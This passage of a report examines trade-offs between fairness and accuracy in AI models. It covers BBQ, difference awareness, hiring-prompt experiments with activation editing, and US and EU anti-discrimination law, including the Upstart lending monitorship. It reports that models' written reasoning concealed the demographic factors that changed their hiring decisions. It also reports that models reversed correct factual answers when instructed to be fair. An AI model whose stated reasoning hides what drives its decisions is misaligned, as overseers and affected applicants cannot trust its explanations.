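| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84 | 0.10 |

Opus 5 answers every ambiguous question correctly but gets 18% of the clear ones wrong. According to Anthropic, a negative score on clear questions means that a model is slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. If all of Opus 5's errors were "cannot be determined" answers, and half of the clear questions had correct answers that confirm a stereotype, it would be right on about 80% of that half and 84% of the rest.

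On BBQ, a model's willingness to name someone works much like a threshold for approving loans. Making the model more cautious improves its answers to ambiguous questions but worsens its answers to clear ones. A model that reads the questions better can improve on both, and one that read them perfectly would show no bias, so BBQ does not force a trade-off. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on all four measures, but the two models may differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing bias.

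### When treating groups alike is the error

Some questions have a correct answer that depends on a person's group. The US military draft, for instance, applies to men but not women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether language models recognise such differences. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups alike.

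Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 questions. The right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of each set. Four of the sets concern facts, including US law. In one question, the right answer is that a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four sets concern values, with questions such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

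The researchers calculate two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions with a relevant difference that the model answers correctly.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct answers, divided by the same number plus the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it should not.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 questions where a difference between groups is relevant and 1,000 where it isn't. It answers 600 of the first kind correctly and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the second. Its difference awareness, the share of the first kind it answers correctly, is 60%. Its contextual awareness, the share of its distinctions between groups that are correct, is 600/800, or 75%. Telling the model to ignore people's groups might reduce these counts to 300 and 50. Contextual awareness would rise to 86%, but difference awareness would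 fall to 30%. A benchmark with only the second kind of question would show the reduction in errors but not the loss of correct answers on the first kind.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness benchmarks but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models showed better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

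The researchers then added four standard instructions against bias to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and some models reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was when told to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

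The factual questions are the best evidence that reducing bias can make answers less accurate. The value questions measure agreement with disputed positions, for example on affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues accept that some users will prefer other values. The question sets are also less varied than their size suggests. The legal set has only 66 distinct scenarios for each kind of question, with each scenario reworded about 15 times, though the researchers' confidence intervals account for this repetition.

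The loss may be avoidable. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognise relevant differences, but fall back on the simpler rule of equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. The study proposes a two-stage prompt that has the model identify relevant differences first and then make the decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than single-stage prompts. If this explanation is right, much of the loss comes from how developers prompt for fairness.

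### Hiring prompts

Equal treatment is a more natural goal when two applicants have the same résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the applicant. They added one of four instructions against bias to every prompt.

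In simple prompts, these instructions kept the differences in interview rates close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. The difference for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. With details about Meta in the prompt, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed differences of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these differences, but they returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

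Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either characteristic.

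They then tried changing the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. At each layer, the edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on simple invented cases that differ by race or sex, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, scaling by how much each number normally varies. This gives a direction u along which the groups differ.
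3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u.
4. While the model is in use, replace every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. If the averages for two groups are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4 along that direction and is otherwise unchanged, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

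In the four open models, the edit reduced the differences to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. Although the researchers had derived the directions from other data, the edit also worked when résumés mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, a clue that deleting names would not have removed.

To check for a loss of general ability, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

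| Model | Change in points | MMLU before the edit | MMLU after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B lost very little accuracy, but Gemma-3 12B gave about 37 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Much of the loss depended on the method, as with tabular models.

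These figures compare fairness in hiring with general knowledge, not with the quality of hiring decisions. Nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well. But if a name has no bearing on job performance, a model that accepts a résumé under one name and rejects the same résumé under another must be wrong in one of the two cases. Making the decisions consistent could therefore improve accuracy, unless the model then gives the wrong answer in both cases.

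The test is also narrower than demographic parity, because a model could pass it and still select far more men than women for interviews if their real résumés differed. It resembles the test of individual fairness in which Antonucci and colleagues changed only a person's sensitive characteristics. Karvonen and Marks covered only two races and two sexes, and their prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. An employer that uses a commercial model through an online interface generally cannot edit its activations.

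### Does reducing one bias increase another?

Removing a direction to reduce bias predates today's language models. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and removed it. Gonen and Goldberg later found that stereotyped words still clustered together after such a correction.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods of reducing bias on ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Two removed a direction from the activations, one at a single layer and the other at the last five. A third added an instruction to the prompt, and the fourth changed some of the model's parameters. Each method targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds.

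They used StereoSet, in which each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. The coherence score is the percentage of items in which the model finds at least one of the first two continuations more probable than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

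coherence × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The methods sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they often increased other biases or made the model less coherent. Chand and colleagues attribute this to entanglement. If a model's direction for gender overlaps with its direction for profession, removing the first also changes the second.

The title refers to a theorem about optimisation, under which a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. The theorem does not establish that reducing gender bias must increase racial bias, so evidence for that trade-off must come from the experiments. Some of their measurements are imprecise. For example, only 78 items concern religion, so a stereotype score near 50 on those items has a margin of error of about 11 points. Comparing the same items before and after a change is more precise.

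The combined score can also be misleading. A model that ranks the three continuations at random prefers the unrelated one in a third of cases, so the formula gives it 67 for both coherence and the combined score (Chand and colleagues give 50 for both). A much more useful model, with a coherence of 95 and a stereotype score of 65, also gets a combined score of 67. Developers therefore need to look at coherence and the stereotype score separately.

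*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found a similar effect after training models to reduce gender bias. Overall results improved, but in ambiguous contexts the models became significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. An average can hide such harm. For example, if performance rises by 6 points in clear contexts and falls by 4 in ambiguous ones, the average over equal numbers of each rises by 1 point.

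Reducing bias does not always lower performance. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested two debiasing methods on BBQ questions about gender, nationality and religion. Both reduced bias on ambiguous questions and barely changed accuracy on clear ones.

### How much carries over from loan models

The earlier theorems apply when a language model makes yes-or-no decisions about people and someone records the outcomes. For example, a bank could use a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of repaying. Unequal base rates would create the same conflict between calibration and equalized odds, and the bank could still set a separate threshold for each group. But when a model writes a letter or answers a legal question, there is no score to apply a threshold to, and the model often has no information about the group of the person asking.

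The practical lessons apply to language models better than the theorems do. Tabular models often show the same conflict between characteristics that Chand and colleagues found, so their results are not surprising. The hiring prompts worked in one setting but not in another, like the chest X-ray networks that were fair in Boston but not elsewhere. Compression could also change close decisions in a language model, so a developer who compresses a model after reducing its bias should test it again.

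Reducing bias in a language model can damage its performance on unrelated tasks, a problem that a loan model doesn't really have because it has only one task. A developer cannot test everything that people might ask a language model to do, and MMLU covers only part of it. An edit that hides information about sex from a model might make hiring fairer but leave the model less able to explain how the military draft treats men and women, and MMLU might not detect the loss.

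## How do law and institutions treat a loss of accuracy?

US anti-discrimination law can oblige a lender or employer to replace its model with a less discriminatory one that serves the business about as well. Neither Congress nor the courts have set a figure for how much accuracy the company must give up. Federal agencies have been abandoning this part of the law since April 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record such trade-offs but does not specify how to settle them.

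### The three-step test

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), written by a civil rights law firm, sets out three questions that decide whether a model's disparate impact is unlawful:

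1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

In court, the company has to prove the second point, and the people suing it have to prove the third.

In the loan example, the bank approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so B's approval rate is 0.43 times A's. Under a traditional rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The bank would probably pass the second step, because its scores predict repayment. The case would then depend on the third step, where it matters legally whether the bank's model lies on the Pareto frontier. If the model lies below the frontier, the bank has little excuse for not using a fairer one.

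If the model is on the frontier, the outcome depends on how well a fairer alternative must serve the company's needs, and official standards differ. Until 2026, the test in the commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, was whether other means could "reasonably" achieve the need "as well". In a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court required alternatives to be "equally effective". Under the housing department's 2013 rule, another practice only had to be able to serve the company's interests. A fairer model that cut a bank's profit by 2% might fail the Supreme Court's test but pass the housing department's.

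### Why a lender cannot simply use two thresholds

Cruz and Hardt found that group thresholds matched or beat every other fairness method they tested on tabular data, but US lenders generally may not use such thresholds. Lending law treats using a protected characteristic in a credit model as disparate treatment, with few exceptions. The same applies to a close proxy, meaning a variable that predicts repayment only or mainly because it reveals someone's group. A bank that required a 0.6 chance of repayment from applicants of one race and 0.4 from those of another would openly break this rule. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

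This restriction can increase the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. In the loan example, the bank loses far more accuracy under demographic parity if it may not consider applicants' groups. Lenders can still use data on groups while developing a model, for example to compare versions with different variables, as long as the finished model applies the same rule to everyone.

### The models that Upstart could have used

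Upstart's online platform helps banks approve and price consumer loans, using information on applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this. Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to Upstart's model and data.

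In the first step, the monitor looked for groups whose approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and whose shortfall was unlikely to be due to chance. Only Black applicants met both conditions. In the second step, the monitor assumed that predicting defaults and early repayments was a legitimate need.

For the third step, the monitor trained many versions of the model with different sets of variables and different settings. It judged them by Upstart's own error measure, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment. The existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative with an average error within 10 points of the existing model's would serve its needs as well.

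| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Worse, but fewer wrong refusals |

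The monitor would not have recommended Model 4, which exceeded the limit. It would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the existing model before the analysis was finished.

The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so they may overstate the loss from any model that disagrees with it. Nobody knows how the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid, and some might have been profitable. Model 2's result on defaulters also suggests that much of its extra error may concern early repayment, which costs investors interest but does not mean the borrower was a bad risk.

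Differences in accuracy between models may also shrink when the models are used on new loans. In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified model and a fairer version of it on loans made before December 2018. The fairer version's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This is weak evidence, because the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to remove.

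### How much loss is too much?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on an acceptable loss of accuracy. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. Upstart compares two models on the same test data and checks whether the difference in accuracy is statistically significant. The monitor replied that a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. It also warned that lenders who insist on equal performance will rarely adopt a fairer model, because developers have optimised the existing model for the measure used in the comparison.

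Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference because it tests both models on the same people. The monitor was right that detecting a difference does not show whether it matters, but the monitor's own limit does not show that either. The limit is based on a standard error, which depends on how much test data a lender has. With roughly ten times as much data, the limit would be about a third as wide, although each point of error would cost the lender just as much. When the monitor allowed for the larger number of tests that Upstart runs, its limit fell from 10 points to about 5, which Model 2 only just met.

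A better rule would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, measured by its effect on the business. Some lenders already do something similar. If they tolerate a 5% fall in a model's performance before rebuilding it, they also accept a less discriminatory alternative that performs up to 5% worse. A court could reasonably ask why a lender tolerates a loss from an ageing model but refuses an equal loss for the sake of fairness.

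Fairer loan approvals may also come with less accurate predictions for the people they are meant to help. Caro and Gillis (2024) show that reducing inequality in outcomes can widen differences in accuracy between groups if lenders make noisy decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers. They propose that regulators weigh both disparities. The Upstart monitor had a rule against alternative models that predicted meaningfully worse for a protected group, but did not check whether Model 2 complied.

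### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. Federal agencies have since acted on it in several areas:

- **Federally funded programmes.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
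- **Housing.** In January 2026 HUD (2026), the housing department, proposed removing its own disparate impact rules.
- **Credit.** In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.
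- **Consumer protection.** In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would no longer bring disparate impact claims. It also changed the terms of three earlier settlements, as Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* describes.
- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

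The FTC argues that disparate impact liability pushes companies to consider race and balance their results to avoid lawsuits. This argument has some merit, since the Upstart monitor searched for models that would approve more Black applicants. But the law did not require equal approval rates. A company could keep a model with a large disparity if no alternative adequately served its needs, and the models the monitor considered did not use an applicant's race.

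Employers and landlords can still face private lawsuits over disparate impact after a regulation is withdrawn, because the statute behind it remains in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

The position is less certain for credit. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact or use the wording about effects found in other laws. Opponents reply that its ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic means the same as language the Supreme Court has already read to cover effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) sets out both arguments. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, Lina Khan, then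 head of the FTC, said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to face the question had accepted disparate impact under the Act.

As of December 2026, the new credit rule is in force while two lawsuits challenge it. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and written arguments continue until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that they also object to new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which are an exception to the ban on considering group membership and let lenders direct credit to disadvantaged groups.

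States can still enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and health care, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

### Do anti-discrimination laws force AI to give false answers?

The federal government is also challenging state laws on the grounds that they make AI less accurate. On 7 July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights organisation, notes in its objection that an executive order had directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The draft suggests that civil rights laws may force models to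 produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The ACLU (2026) replies that these laws regulate conduct. Refusing someone a job or a loan is an act, so a ban on unfair refusals does not compel anyone to say something false. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, adds that biased data are a major source of inaccuracy.

Whether the FTC's claim is true depends on how a company complies. If the bank changes only whom it approves, its scores stay just as accurate. If it reweights the training data, the score of an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying can drop from 0.6 to an incorrect 0.5. But if the bank's records are biased, a fairness requirement can make its decisions more accurate.

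The claim is strongest for language models that answer factual questions, since Wang and colleagues found that instructions against bias could make them reverse correct answers. It is much weaker as an objection to the search for less discriminatory alternatives, because a lender can replace one imperfect credit model with another of similar accuracy without falsifying anything.

Colorado has already weakened its law. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, after months of political and legal pressure (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It instead requires documentation, transparency and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It is due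 to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies can still be liable for discrimination, and the law voids contracts that would make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of these tools.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for credit scoring, hiring and several other uses as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. If other data would not be enough, it also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, under strict conditions. Article 15 requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, including resistance to altered inputs and poisoned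 training data.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between groups. Article 9 requires developers to consider how its requirements interact and to strike an appropriate balance. An annex requires them to record any trade-offs they made in the technical documentation. A bank would have to explain its decision whether it gave up 2 points of accuracy to halve a disparity or kept both the accuracy and the disparity.

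These duties were originally due to apply to lending and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. The original date applies unless the postponement became law in time. The standards can specify how to test for bias, accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not specify how to weigh these against each other.

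EU equality law applies alongside the Act. It allows a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Like the US test, this test leads courts to ask about alternatives but sets no numerical threshold.

### Does the frontier describe the choice honestly?

Supporters of estimating the frontier argue that it shows people what they are choosing between. For example, the estimates of violent crime by Corbett-Davies and colleagues let the public weigh those crimes against unequal rates of detention. A court that refuses to measure the trade-off still makes one, but without knowing what it gives up. Measuring the alternatives can also help the worse-off group. The Upstart monitor could argue for Model 2 only because it had trained the model and estimated its effects.

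Cooper and Abrams object that much of this research presents value judgements as mathematical facts. They identify four assumptions: that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality adequately models fairness, that researchers can measure both without regard to history, and that collecting more data on marginalised people is a reasonable remedy. They argue that these assumptions can produce unfairness. If past discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, for example, a model scores higher on accuracy when it repeats that discrimination. Collecting more data can also mean more surveillance of people who are already watched too closely.

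Their criticism applies more to the choice of axes than to the curve. Upstart's measure counts early repayment as well as default, which makes sense for an investor but less so for someone deciding who deserves a loan. A chart can also leave out options such as changing what the model predicts, or not using a model at all, as Amsterdam decided for welfare applications. A frontier can therefore be correct for the options and measures it includes and still be a poor guide to policy. But even if policymakers reject the frontier, a programme with 500 places still has to turn people away when more apply.

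Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality can justify some losses but object to levelling down by default. They argue that equality law aims to improve the position of disadvantaged people, and that making others worse off usually does not help them. It can also cause resentment and weaken solidarity between groups. They argue that even if someone who values equality for its own sake might accept such a loss, developers would have to justify it in the particular case, which they rarely do. The objection is weaker when places are limited, because denying a place to one person allows another to have it.

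### How people choose

Members of the public may disagree with lawyers and researchers about how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States, asking each about automated decisions in one of four settings: prison sentences, medical insurance, mortgages or jobs. For the choice between accuracy and fairness, participants picked one of four systems, ranging from strongly biased but otherwise correct to unbiased but highly incorrect.

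| Setting | Chose one of the two more accurate options | Chose the most accurate option, with strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 80% | 45% |
| Medical insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgage | 75% | 43% |
| Job | 68% | 37% |

Many participants considered a wrong decision unfair in itself. Answers to this question did not differ statistically significantly between settings, so they give no clear evidence that people weigh accuracy against fairness differently in hiring and sentencing.

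The survey's wording probably made bias easier to accept, because it described bias as favouring people with brown hair, who have no comparable history of discrimination. Some participants said that favouring one group was less harmful than marginalising another, but when jobs are limited, favouring brunettes also disadvantages everyone else. The options also meant that participants could remove bias only by accepting "highly incorrect" results, a far larger loss of accuracy than in the loan example or the programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the public would reject a model like Upstart's Model 2.

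People were more divided when choosing between fairness and protection against manipulation. Most preferred protection for mortgages (67%), prison sentences (60%) and insurance (55%), but 51% preferred fairness for jobs. Some participants saw bias learned from data as a technical flaw but manipulation as deliberate discrimination, which they found harder to excuse.
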